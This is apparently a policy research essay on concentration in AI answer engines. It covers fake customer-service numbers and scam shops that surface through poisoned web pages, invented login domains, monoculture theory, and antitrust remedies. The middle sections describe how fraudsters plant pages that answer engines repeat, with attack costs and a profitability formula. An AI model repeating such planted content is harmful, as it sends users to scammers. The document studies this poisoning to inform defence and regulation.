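But engines need not be very similar to repeat the same falsehood. On average, an engine repeated details from 45% of the inventions, so two unrelated engines would often have repeated the same ones by chance. A planted falsehood in a data void is like a hard exam question, which many models get wrong even if they have little in common. Adding another engine might not help, because its search would find the same false pages and nothing to contradict them.

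Some engines resisted the falsehoods. DeepSeek, for example, cited none of the researchers' articles in either the original test or the one with ten inventions. It had spread its citations more evenly across websites than any of the other nine engines, but one engine is too few to show whether that protected it.

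## Does concentration make fraud pay more?

Fraudsters plant falsehoods in answer engines to make money. In the best-documented version, a scammer publishes a phone number online and claims it belongs to an airline or bank. When an answer engine repeats the number, customers who need help call the scammer. An engine with more users can send the scammer more callers, so a concentrated market may make this fraud more profitable.

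### Fake customer-service numbers

In the summer of 2025, Alex Rivlin, a property developer from Las Vegas, needed a shuttle for a cruise. Google's AI Overview displayed a customer-service number for Royal Caribbean, and Rivlin called it. According to Slashdot's *Google's 'AI Overview' Pointed Him to a Customer Service Number*, which quotes a Washington Post report, the person who answered knew the price and pickup points of the company's shuttles in Venice. Rivlin gave them a card number and found suspicious charges the next day.

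The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1187* puts the fraudulent charges at $768. BABL AI's *Google AI Search Surfaces Scam Number, Dupes Traveler in Cruise Booking Fraud* (2025) instead gives $768 as the price Rivlin agreed to on the phone, before discovering the fraudulent charges. Rivlin cancelled the card and got the charges reversed.

In December 2025, Aurascape, a company that sells AI security products, described a larger campaign. Scammers had put fake airline numbers on hacked government and university websites, in YouTube descriptions and in Yelp reviews. Perplexity presented one of these numbers as the official Emirates reservations line, and a question about British Airways produced the same number. AI Overviews gave several fake numbers for Emirates, with booking instructions. According to Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning*, one overview cited ten sources, all of which scammers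 had planted or altered.

Wired reported in early 2026 that AI Overviews were still giving out scam phone numbers. The numbers probably came from various obscure websites, according to Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026). That September, three Israeli researchers said they had detected active attacks on customers of 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that thousands of new posts with fake numbers appeared every day.

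An airline's own website should be a reliable source for its phone number, but companies often make their numbers hard to find. Rivlin could not find Royal Caribbean's number in its app, although the company says it is there. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* describes a customer in India who called a supposed helpline for the delivery service Swiggy Instamart. The person who answered asked the customer to share their screen and accept a request for money. Swiggy Instamart offers support only by chat, so any phone number an engine gave for it would have been wrong.

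Answer engines nearly always give a phone number when asked for one. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* tested seven AI systems with 178 prompts. Perplexity and Google's AI Mode gave a number 99% of the time and ChatGPT 97%, but only 64% of the numbers matched the company's own page. Most of the numbers that didn't match may not have been fraudulent, since a wrong number can be out of date or belong to a different department.

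The victims whose stories reach the press have often recovered their money. In *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results*, Couch-Friedman (2026) describes how Marcia Hannon needed to change a group's flights with Swiss International Air Lines. The number on the tickets was disconnected and the airline's online chat had 47 people waiting, so Hannon called a number she found on Google, though not necessarily in an AI answer. The scammer tried to charge $4,500 to her card, but American Express flagged the charge as suspicious and declined it.

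The losses may be larger than these cases suggest. Couch-Friedman regularly helps travellers who have lost thousands of dollars this way, and reports that banks are refunding such charges less often. Some victims may not know they have lost anything. According to Globes, some fake call centres offer to help with genuine requests but charge far more than the official price.

### Wrong login addresses and fake shops

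Answer engines can also send people to the wrong website. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, Netcraft asked a model where to log in to the services of 50 brands. SC Media's *Incorrect links output by LLMs could lead to phishing, researchers say* identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model gave 131 web hostnames, and the brands did not control 34% of them. Nearly 30% of the 131 were unregistered or inactive, and about 5% belonged to unrelated businesses.

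Most of these addresses were therefore not scams yet, but a criminal could register an unused one and wait for visitors. The criminal doesn't need to plant any pages, because the model supplies the false address. Asking the model the same questions other users ask shows which false addresses it produces.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this practice phantom squatting and has found real examples. It put 685,339 queries about 913 brands to two language models and collected 2.1 million web addresses. More than 13,000 of them, about 0.6%, were confirmed as malicious. Unit 42 also predicted some of the invented addresses 18 to 51 days before attackers registered them.

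If two models invent the same address, a fraudster who registers it can catch users of both. This could happen without the models reading the same page, as with the code modules that several models invented. But Netcraft tested only one model, and Unit 42's totals do not show how often its two models invented the same addresses.

Netcraft also found that Perplexity's first source for the login page of the bank Wells Fargo was a link to a phishing page, designed to steal passwords. In that case the scam site already existed. TechSpot's *PSA* reports a similar problem with fake shops: the scam-checking service Ask Silver found copies of defunct brands' websites in ChatGPT's answers.

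The best comparison between engines comes from the company Podqi, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity questions such as where to buy a brand's products and whether the brand had regional websites. The study covered about 151 brands and 6,795 answers (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*). Podqi counted sites that impersonated retailers, posed as defunct ones or sold knock-offs.

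Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that 57% of the answers showing a risky site recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment, and only 9% warned the user. Smaller brands were more likely to lose out to scam sites, perhaps because fewer reliable pages mention them.

### What a large engine is worth to a fraudster

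Suppose 100,000 people a month ask answer engines for a company's phone number. If an engine with half of these users shows a fake number in 2% of its answers, it exposes 1,000 people to it. An engine with a 5% share and the same error rate exposes 100. If both engines take the same effort to attack, a successful attack on the larger one reaches ten times as many people.

Suppose that one in twenty of the people exposed loses $500, and that a fraudster pays $5,000 a month to get a fake number into an engine's answers.

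| Engine's share of users | People exposed | Fraudster's takings | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 profit |
| 10% | 200 | $5,000 | Breaks even |
| 5% | 100 | $2,500 | $2,500 loss |

In general, an engine is worth attacking if its market share is larger than

k / (Q × f × c × L),

where *k* is the cost of the attack, *Q* the number of people asking, *f* the share of answers with the fake, *c* the share of exposed people who pay and *L* the average loss. With these numbers, the threshold is 10%. By Sensor Tower's May 2026 figures, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are all above it, with 84% of chatbot users between them. In a market of twenty equal engines, none would be worth attacking on its own.

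Concentration could therefore make new fraud profitable, as well as draw existing fraud to the largest engine. But this assumes that the fraudster must pay separately to target each engine. The scammers in Aurascape's report put their pages on the open web, where any engine can find them. If the same $5,000 of pages works on three of the twenty small engines, it brings in $7,500, a profit of $2,500. In the Fudan experiment with ten invented subjects, planted articles reached an average of 4.5 out of ten engines, so splitting the market might offer little protection.

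The threshold in the illustration also depends on how much an attack costs. The Fudan researchers paid a promotion firm $14 to get an invented technique into one engine's answers. At that price, the threshold falls to 0.03% of the market, so nearly every engine is worth attacking. A fake number for a major airline probably costs more to place, because it has to compete with the airline's real number.

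A large engine may also be harder to fool. The next table combines Podqi's results with Sensor Tower's user shares, assuming that each engine's share of shopping questions equals its share of users.

| Engine | Share of chatbot users | Answers with a risky shop | Risky answers per 100,000 questions in the whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46% | 8% | About 3,700 |
| Gemini | 28% | 4% | About 1,100 |
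| Perplexity | At most 5% | 15% | At most 750 |

A shopper was most at risk on Perplexity, the smallest of the three, but ChatGPT would produce about five times as many risky answers in total as Perplexity. A fraudster would earn more from ChatGPT, but by less than its size suggests. The results do not show how much effort fraudsters put into each engine. Many of the shops may have been built to catch people using ordinary search, and Perplexity may be worse at filtering them out.

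### Fake numbers in ordinary search

Scammers put fake numbers into Google's results long before AI Overviews existed. The Washington Post column *Don't trust Google for customer service numbers. It might be a scam* (Ovide, 2024) reports that apparent impostors of Delta and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase appeared in Google's "People also ask" box. It also reports that people with detailed knowledge of Google said they took about 22 minutes to get a bogus business number into a prominent place in its results.

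This history weakens the claim that answer engines created a new kind of fraud, but not the claim that concentration attracts fraud. Ordinary web search is even more concentrated than the chatbot market, and a scammer who got a phone number onto Google's first page could already reach most of the people searching for it. The planted pages that mislead AI Overviews may also appear in the search results below the overview.

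AI answers could still make each fake more effective. A list of links may show the real company's site next to the scammer's, but an AI answer can present a single phone number as official. Google's highlighted boxes already did something similar before AI Overviews, so the change may be smaller than a comparison with a plain list of links suggests.

A chatbot can also make a scam that started elsewhere more believable. Willison (2024) describes a man who asked Meta's AI chatbot whether a phone number was a Facebook helpline. The chatbot said it was, but the number belonged to a scammer. Although checking a number is normally a sensible precaution, here checking it with the chatbot caused the harm.

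### Removing a fake number

When Google removes a fake number from its answers, it protects all its users at once. In the illustration, the engine with half the market exposes about 33 people a day. If it removes the fake after three days, it exposes 100 people in all, the same as an engine with a 5% share that takes a month. A large engine can therefore make up for its size by acting ten times as fast.

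Google told the Post in August 2025 that it had "taken action" on several of the numbers the newspaper identified and was working on "broader improvements to address rarer queries like these". TechSpot's *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers* adds that Google had removed the specific examples. But scammers can publish new numbers after old ones are removed, and Couch-Friedman found AI Overviews and AI Mode still presenting scam numbers as official in October 2026.

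Removing the planted pages may not work quickly either. OpenAI said ChatGPT's information can take time to update after somebody removes abusive content from the web. Globes reports that archived copies can keep supplying fake numbers to AI systems.

Companies also have to accept that there is a problem to fix. When the Israeli researchers reported their findings, Google replied that its programme for rewarding people who find security flaws does not cover misleading AI-generated information. OpenAI closed their report as "not reproducible" because its models' answers vary. But failing to reproduce a fake proves little. A fake that appears in 2% of answers could reach a thousand people a month, yet ten attempts to reproduce it would all miss it 82% of the time. An investigator would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it.

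After Aurascape published its findings, Gizmodo asked Perplexity for the Emirates phone number. Perplexity would not give one, even when pressed, and directed Gizmodo to the airline's website. This suggests a more durable repair, since withholding phone numbers would protect users against new fake numbers as well as known ones, provided that the engine gives the right web address. But this was one company's answer about one airline, and the broader case for central repair depends on more than phone numbers.

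### One number in two engines

The cruise fraud is the clearest case of the same fake information appearing in several engines. The Post's reporter found the number Rivlin had called in both Google and ChatGPT, where it was also falsely listed as the customer-service line of other cruise companies, including Disney and Princess. OpenAI did not dispute that ChatGPT had used pages with the number, and said that many of them appeared to be gone. The known victim used Google, so the case does not show that ChatGPT also caused a loss.

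The published details do not show whether the two engines found the same planted pages independently or through a shared index. A shared index is possible because ChatGPT was reportedly using resold Google results at the time.

Other evidence that one planted number reaches two engines is weaker. Aurascape found fake Emirates numbers on both Perplexity and AI Overviews, but did not report that the two gave the same number. According to Frank on Fraud, ChatGPT gave out numbers from the hacked sites, but Aurascape's announcement does not include this claim. ZeroFox, another security company, found one planted number in both Gemini and Google, but both are products of the same company. The Israeli study's count of 374 brands measures how widespread the attacks are, not how often one number reaches two engines.

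Two companies' engines can give the same wrong phone number even without a fraudster. In a case from November 2026, Gemini and ChatGPT both gave out a Spanish engineer's private number as the contact for pharmacies and other businesses. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reports that the engineer received at least eight misdirected calls or messages in three months.

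### Have AI answers increased total losses?

Counting the people who lost money after trusting an AI answer would not show whether fraud had increased, because some of them would previously have found a fake phone number in ordinary search results. Suppose 1,000 people lose money through ordinary results in one year, and the next year 600 lose money through AI answers and 400 through ordinary results. Fraud through AI has grown from nothing to 600 cases, but the total is still 1,000.

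An experiment could separate new losses from displaced ones. Google could hide AI Overviews from a random group of people searching for customer-service numbers, then compare how often people with and without the overviews saw or called a fake number. Banks' fraud reports could show how much the callers lost. To test the effect of concentration, researchers would also need to compare losses per thousand searches on large and small engines. If fraudsters focus on large engines, people using those engines should lose more per search, not just more in total.

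The loss figures reported in the press in 2026 are not suitable for this comparison. Sohail (2026), in *Scammers Are Weaponizing AI For Their Nefarious Goals*, puts US consumers' losses to AI-related scams at close to $1 billion. But that label covers scams in which criminals use AI, such as the cloned voices, deepfakes and AI-generated messages described in Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Scams Drain Household Finances as Fraudsters Target Victims* (2026). Someone who finds a fake phone number in an AI Overview and then speaks to a human scammer may not mention AI when reporting the crime. A count of AI-related scams could miss that loss while including many unrelated to answer engines.

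Crime reports would be more useful if they recorded where each victim found the number, since the source is not always a search engine or chatbot. *Scammers pose as airline customer support to help with your complaints* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes scammers who look for people complaining about airlines on social media and offer to help. Google and OpenAI could also search their records to estimate how many people saw a number before the company removed it. Their published replies to the Post included no such estimate.

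## Could a concentrated system be safer than a diverse one?

Much of the theory of AI monoculture is about hiring, where many employers may come to rank applicants with the same software. Some of its arguments also apply to answer engines, but others depend on features of the job market that web information lacks.

### When better advice leaves everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm, which is more accurate than either firm's own ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest person on its list who is still available. If both use the algorithm, they get the same list, including any mistakes in it.

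Suppose there are three candidates and only the best of them is worth hiring. In one version of the model, the probability of a ranking is proportional to

φ^(−d),

where *d* is the number of pairs in the wrong order and φ measures accuracy. Let φ be 2 for each firm's own ranking and 2.2 for the algorithm. The algorithm then puts the good candidate first 60% of the time, compared with 57% for a firm's own ranking.

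| Rankings used | Firm A hires the good candidate | Firm B does | Either firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm uses its own | 44.2% | 44.2% | 88.4% |
| A uses the algorithm, B its own | 46.3% | 43.1% | 89.4% |
| Both use the algorithm | 43.8% | 43.8% | 87.6% |

If firm B uses its own ranking, firm A can raise its chance from 44.2% to 46.3% by switching to the algorithm. Firm B can then raise its own chance from 43.1% to 43.8% by switching too. Each firm gains by switching whatever the other does, but once both have switched, both are worse off than when they started. The loss comes from the firm that chooses second. If the algorithm has overlooked the good candidate, a second firm with its own ranking might still notice them, while one using the same algorithm just takes the next name.

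The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one example with two firms, their total value is about 4% lower when both use the algorithm. In another with three firms, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that losses like these could persist because nobody notices them. They also found that sharing an algorithm makes no difference, or even helps, under some models of the rankings.

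In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that firms that freely choose their sources of hiring advice get at least half the total value they could have had, however many firms and sources there are (this is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper). This holds only if each source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Otherwise, the loss has no limit. A data void can break this condition, because planted pages may make an engine more likely to give the false answer than the true one. The proof also assumes that hiring anyone is at least as good as hiring no one, whereas a false answer can leave a reader worse off than no answer.

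Readers do not compete for correct answers the way firms compete for candidates, so if a shared engine is right 95% of the time and people's separate sources are right 90% of the time, everyone who switches is better informed. The paradox returns when people pool what they know. Suppose three editors vote on whether a claim is true. If they use separate sources that err independently, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If all three use the shared engine, the majority is right only 95% of the time, even though each editor is better informed.

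### Jobs are limited, but believers are not

The most common objection to monoculture in hiring is that the same people may be turned down everywhere. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) call this risk outcome homogenisation in *Picking on the Same Person*. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the objection in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* and defend monoculture more generally. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.

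Suppose that 90 firms have one job each and 100 people apply. Ten people will go without work whichever algorithms the firms use. If the firms share one algorithm, the person it ranks second misses the first job but gets the next. If they use 90 different algorithms, a person whom every algorithm ranks second can get no job at all, provided each firm has a different favourite. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm with an extreme bias could shut out a whole social group, but they point out that a mix of algorithms could do the same, even if none of them ranked all the group's members last.

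This reply works because the number of jobs is fixed, whereas the number of people who believe a falsehood can vary. If a million people ask a question, anywhere from none to all of them can get the wrong answer. Hedden and Raghavan recognise that their argument does not cover every field. They give the example of film awards, where every jury can honour the same actor, so a shared ranking would leave more actors without a prize.

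Publishers are in the same position as the actors. If each answer cites three sites, ten engines with different rankings could cite thirty sites between them, while ten engines with the same ranking would cite only three. The other sites would lose any visitors those citations might have brought.

### Gaming one system or several

A single system also gives cheats a single target, but one that averages several scores may be a better defence than many separate systems. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a model in which a trick greatly raises a candidate's score on one test, while real improvement raises it modestly on all of them. Having many tests should therefore encourage real improvement, but they reply that a candidate can still pick one firm and learn to game its software. Averaging makes such a trick less useful. If a trick adds ten points to one of five scores and real improvement adds three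 points to each, the trick raises the average by two points and the improvement raises it by three.

Fraudsters do not face that choice, because honest work cannot make a fake airline number real. Averaging can still stop them if their trick works on only one system, but it fails if most systems read the planted pages and treat them as true. In the Fudan test with ten inventions, between zero and eight of the ten engines repeated invented details about each one. A combined system that followed the majority could have kept some of those falsehoods from all users but passed others on to all of them.

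### One system that averages many

Hedden and Raghavan concede that independent systems together gather more information than one system of the same quality. They propose pooling that information in a single system. They tested this with 1,000 simulated candidates, whose true values had a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate of a candidate's value had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5.

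In the ordinary monoculture, all firms used the same estimate of each candidate, and in the polyculture, each firm had its own. In the "ensemble monoculture", all firms used the average of those estimates. Firms hired the best people in the ensemble monoculture, with the polyculture a close second and the ordinary monoculture further behind. This held for every number of firms tested, and whether firms hired in turn or all at once.

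The ensemble's advantage depends on the errors being independent. Averaging divides the error of one estimate by the square root of the effective number of opinions, the measure used earlier for AI models. That number falls as the correlation ρ between errors rises, so averaging helps less.

| Estimates averaged | Error if ρ = 0 | Error if ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
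| 9 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

Kohli measured a correlation close to 0.4 among nine AI judges. At that level, averaging nine estimates removes about a third of the error, compared with two thirds if the errors were independent, and adding more estimates cannot bring it below 0.32. Hedden and Raghavan raise the same problem for polyculture, because correlated errors also reduce what separate systems can learn together. Correlation therefore weakens the case for having many engines as well as the case for combining them.

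Averaging the answers of AI models has worked in some tests. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes an experiment in which the median forecast of 12 models on 31 questions was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people, although that is too few questions to rule out a modest difference. It also cautions that a wide spread of estimates does not show that their errors are independent. For example, ten models could give very different figures for a country's population, all of them too high.

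The answers to most questions put to an answer engine also can't be averaged. An airline either owes compensation or it doesn't, so a system that combines several models has to choose one answer, perhaps by majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that voting did worse than the best single model, and concludes that reliability has to come from better models or sources instead of consensus.

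#### Can one company supply its own variety?

A company could train several models itself and compare their answers. Some errors come from unlucky random choices during training. For a class of stable training methods, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) proved in *Monoculture Robust Learning* that training more models on the same data makes it exponentially less likely that all of them make such an error on the same case. Retraining on the same data cannot fix errors caused by gaps in that data.

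If one web page in 1,000 explains an obscure compensation rule, a random sample of 1,000 pages has a 37% chance of missing the rule (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and every model trained on a sample that misses it will lack it. With a sample of 5,000 pages, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues conclude that running several models "provides false security unless backed by genuinely independent data streams".

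They also cite an earlier mathematical result showing that two models trained on separate halves of the data can fail together less often than one model trained on all of it fails, although each is less accurate. A single company could therefore create some variety, but only within the data it has collected. If the company never crawled the regulator's site, no split of its data will recover the rule.

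An ensemble of different companies' engines would have more varied data, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone would build one, because the ensemble might have to repeat the work of every separate system. ChatGPT appears to mix search indexes, which would make it a partial version of such an ensemble. If such a product became so popular that its suppliers went out of business, it would lose the independent estimates that made it accurate.

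### Finding the better source

Hedden and Raghavan consider a lack of exploration perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They simulated people who choose in turn between two options, each of which succeeds with an unknown probability. Each person picks the option with the better record in the results they can see. In the monoculture, they see all earlier results. In the polyculture, they see only their own group's results, plus a few starting results that everyone shares.

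After 1,000 choices, the researchers checked whether the combined results pointed to the better option. The monoculture failed this test more often, and more groups meant fewer failures. Hedden and Raghavan also proved that polyculture does better over a long enough period, however good the two options are.

The monoculture fails when the better option, by chance, does badly on its first few tries. Everyone then abandons it, so nobody collects the evidence that would show it is better. A separate group may have better luck. Suppose an engine has a 10% chance of wrongly giving up on the best site about passenger rights. If three engines judge sites independently, the chance that all three give up on it is 1 in 1,000. That chance would be higher if they started with some of the same evidence, as the groups in the simulation did.

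In hiring, a firm that loses its favourite candidate has to try somebody else, so even a shared ranking leads to some exploration. Hedden and Raghavan ran another simulation with that rule, and polyculture still did better than ordinary monoculture. An ensemble that pooled all the firms' starting information lost less value than either. Engines don't face this restriction because they can all cite the same page. Where everyone is free to pick the same option, Hedden and Raghavan accept that their theorem "gives a strong reason to favor polyculture".

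They add that Google and other large platforms show some lower-rated results to learn more about them, and that users who ignore recommendations also provide new evidence. Both kinds of evidence depend on somebody finding out whether a choice was good. A traveller who gets the wrong compensation rule may be satisfied with it, and the engine could then count the bad source as a success.

#### Trucks fill up, but web pages do not

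A simulated freight market shows how limited supply can break up a shared preference. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 AI agents choose among 20 trucking companies every day for 30 days. On the first day of the standard version, which used a GPT model, the most popular company got 14 to 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. The top three companies together averaged 79% of first choices.

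The favourite soon ran out of trucks and raised its price, so agents tried other companies. The top three companies' share settled at about 42%, still more than twice the 18% expected from random choices. During this correction, the average price rose by about 80% and the shippers' gains from trade halved.

A web page does not fill up or become more expensive when more engines cite it, so nothing comparable would push engines away from a false page. Using different companies' models may not help much either. When Ezaki and colleagues divided the agents among GPT, Claude and Gemini, the top three's share fell only from 46% to 41%. That drop could have been chance, and they ran that version only five times. All the agents also had nearly identical instructions, so independently designed products might differ more.

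Changing the platform to show each company's remaining capacity worked much better. The top three companies' share fell to 29% and the shippers' gains doubled. The platform's operator could make that change once for all 50 agents, and being able to make one change for everyone is also the main practical attraction of a concentrated market for answers.

### One correction for everybody

Large companies can spread the cost of defences over more users. A $10 million team that looks for planted pages costs two cents per user at an engine with 500 million users, but $2 per user at one with five million. Larger companies don't always give better answers, though. In Podqi's study, ChatGPT and Gemini showed risky shops less often than the much smaller Perplexity, but in the broadcasters' news test, Perplexity had the fewest problems and Gemini had by far the most.

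A concentrated system has a clearer advantage in correcting mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 people a day ask a question, that one in 10,000 people who get a wrong answer reports it, and that companies correct a mistake after the first report.

| Who makes the mistake | People misled before repair | Average time to the first report at each engine |
|---|---|---|
| A single engine with all the users | 10,000 | 10 days |
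| One of ten equal engines | 10,000 | 100 days |
| All ten, each waiting for its own report | 100,000 | 100 days |

A mistake by a small engine misleads people more slowly than one by a large engine, but users also take longer to report it, so it misleads as many people before the first report. Ten engines that each get 1% of questions wrong make ten times as many separate mistakes as one engine with the same error rate. If companies relied only on users' reports to find mistakes, the ten engines would therefore mislead ten times as many people in total, even if their errors were unrelated.

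Separate engines have another way to discover errors, because people may notice that two of them disagree. Let *r* be the chance that a misled user reports a mistake without comparing engines, and *c* the extra chance that a comparison leads to a report. With *n* engines and unrelated errors, the separate engines mislead fewer people in total only if

c > (n − 1)r.

With ten engines, comparisons between them would have to produce more than nine times as many reports as users make without comparing. That is unlikely if most people ask only one engine, but journalists and consumer groups who compare several could produce many of those reports. If all the engines make the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it.

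Central repair helps most with errors that would otherwise last for weeks. If a false story matters for only one day, a single engine has little time to correct it, and its advantage over a diverse system in the average number of people misled falls to about 5%. A single engine also misleads everyone at once, which is the worst outcome for a rumour about a failing bank.

#### Fast updates can feed on themselves

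Updating quickly can also do harm when an AI system learns from its users' beliefs. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who form beliefs by listening to each other and to an AI system that learns from their beliefs. If the system updates too quickly, it mostly relearns beliefs it helped to create. Beyond a certain speed, no way of weighting people's views reliably improves what they learn across the range of social networks in the model. This is an argument against learning quickly from the public, but not against quickly using a regulator's page to correct an answer.

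Acemoglu and colleagues also compared one global system with several local ones, each trained on the people who know its topic. Replacing the local systems with the global one made learning worse on at least one topic. But the global system in their model has to give each person's views the same weight on every topic. A real engine that relied on doctors for medicine and lawyers for law might avoid that problem.

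### One system to audit

Hedden and Raghavan suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect under monoculture, because one ranking determines the results. The same applies to checking answers. Suppose an auditor can grade 3,000 answers about medicines and is looking for a dangerous error that appears in one answer in 1,000. With one engine, the auditor has a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. If the auditor divides the answers equally among ten engines, the chance of seeing an equally common error in any given engine is 26%.

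Real audits face this limit. The broadcasters' journalists graded fewer than 700 answers from each of four assistants. With the same effort, they could have graded only about 270 from each of ten assistants.

However, an auditor who has only one engine to study can't use the easiest way to spot a possible error, which is to compare its answers with another engine's. Somebody has to know or look up the right answer every time. Auditing also helps only if the company acts on what the auditor finds. When Google and OpenAI turned down the Israeli researchers' reports about fake phone numbers, people could still switch to another engine, but if there had been only one, everyone would have been left exposed.

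### One owner, and few rewards for being different

The same control that lets a company correct an answer for everybody also lets it spread a wrong one. CrowdStrike's faulty update reached its customers through the same system that normally protected them. A company could also deliberately favour its own websites, or remove a true claim under government pressure. With ten independent companies, somebody would have to persuade or deceive all ten to get the same result.

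Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to limit two other harms of monoculture, the exclusion of some candidates and the loss of information. They argue that film juries have a reason to disagree, because nobody would watch a second ceremony that gave out the same prizes. Likewise, a firm that finds new information can hire good people its rivals have overlooked.

Answer engines gain less from being different than employers do. An employer eventually finds out whether a new employee is good, but many users never learn that an answer was wrong. An engine that corrects a mistake its rivals still make may therefore gain no users, and may even lose some if people compare engines and trust the answer most of them give.

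Building a separate search index is also expensive, while a small company can rent an existing one. Yahoo Scout gave the public another answer engine, but Yahoo rents Bing's index for it, so a page missing from that index is unlikely to appear in Scout's answers.

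## Which measures would reduce the risk?

Suppose one search engine has all the users, and a regulator makes it rent its index to nine new rivals. If each of the ten brands gets a tenth of the market, the market looks competitive by the usual measure, but a page missing from the index is still missing for everybody.

| Market | HHI by brand | HHI by index | Users that one index fault can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
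| One engine | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Ten brands renting one index | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Ten brands, five of them with their own index | 1,000 | 3,000 | 50% |
| Ten brands with ten indexes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

When one company licenses another's model, both companies' products can repeat the same errors. Siri and the Gemini app are different brands, but once both use Google's models, a misconception in those models can reach the users of both.

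### Opening up Google's search data

In August 2024, US District Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in general search. The final judgment followed in December 2025 and lasts six years. As Sharma (2026) explains in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, it requires Google to share data from its web index and about its users' searches with "qualified competitors", which can use the data to build their own search systems. Google must also license its finished search results to them, a practice called syndication. In the first year, a rival may use licensed results for at most 40% of its queries, and that share must fall over the five years of the licence.

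Licensing Google's results immediately puts its ranking behind more brands, while sharing its data might eventually produce new indexes. The falling cap pushes rivals from licensed results towards shared data. With the cap at 40%, a fault in Google's results could affect at most 40% of a rival's queries, compared with all the queries of a brand that licenses all its results. But a rival would probably send Google the rare queries that its own small index handles worst. Planted pages face the least competition on those queries, so the cap may offer little protection there.

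Sharma doubts that most rivals will ever build their own index and hopes that new wholesale suppliers will appear. A competitor of Google provided some of the funding for Sharma's research.

The judgment is still under appeal. In January 2026, Google asked for a delay, arguing that sharing data with companies such as OpenAI would expose trade secrets it could never recover (Reuters, *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data*, 2026). Mehta refused in May because nobody had settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which rivals would qualify, so Google could not yet show any harm (MediaPost, *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*). The Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before a rival gets access, which gives Google time to ask for a delay again (MLex, 2026).

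The government and a group of states have also appealed. The court had not scheduled a hearing as of their 21 October brief, the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026). Both sides had asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

Enforcement will need expert staff for years. The judgment sets up a five-member technical committee. Arnao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Technical Committee*, warn that Google has an incentive to satisfy the judgment's wording while giving rivals little they can use. They want the committee to check how fresh the shared data are and how quickly licensed results arrive. Their model is the committee that oversaw Microsoft's antitrust settlement two decades ago. That committee had an office at Microsoft and access to its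 source code. One of the paper's contributors works for DuckDuckGo, which stands to gain from strict enforcement.

#### The European Union

Under the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest online platforms, the EU ordered Google on 16 July 2026 to share search data with rivals, including AI companies (ABC News' *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android*, 2026). Southern (2026), in *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*, reports that chatbots qualify if they can search the web. The data describe what people searched for, which results they saw, how Google ranked those results and what people clicked, but rivals still have to collect the pages themselves.

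*Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that eligible companies get daily records for five years at prices that reflect Google's costs. Google's attempt to remove more than 90% of unique queries failed. Those unusual queries could help a small search engine with obscure topics, where it has the least data of its own, but they can also identify the people who typed them.

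Talus (2026), chair of the European Data Protection Board, urged the European Commission in May to monitor closely how well the anonymisation of search data worked in practice. Google appealed the Commission's order to share this data in September, saying it would expose "people's private search history" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*).

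In a separate decision, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026), the European Commission found that Google Search ranks Alphabet's own shopping, flight, train and hotel services more favourably than it should.

#### The United Kingdom

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has worked mostly on other layers. In June 2026, it required Google to let publishers keep their pages out of its AI features and to credit sources more clearly (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK*). Later that month, it added rules on fair ranking and letting users move their search data to other services (Telecompaper, *CMA imposes new fair ranking, data portability requirements on Google Search*).

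The opt-out gives publishers something to bargain with, and payments from AI companies could replace some of the income that publishers lose in Chan's model. But if the best publishers opt out without reaching a deal, AI Overviews will have worse pages to draw on.

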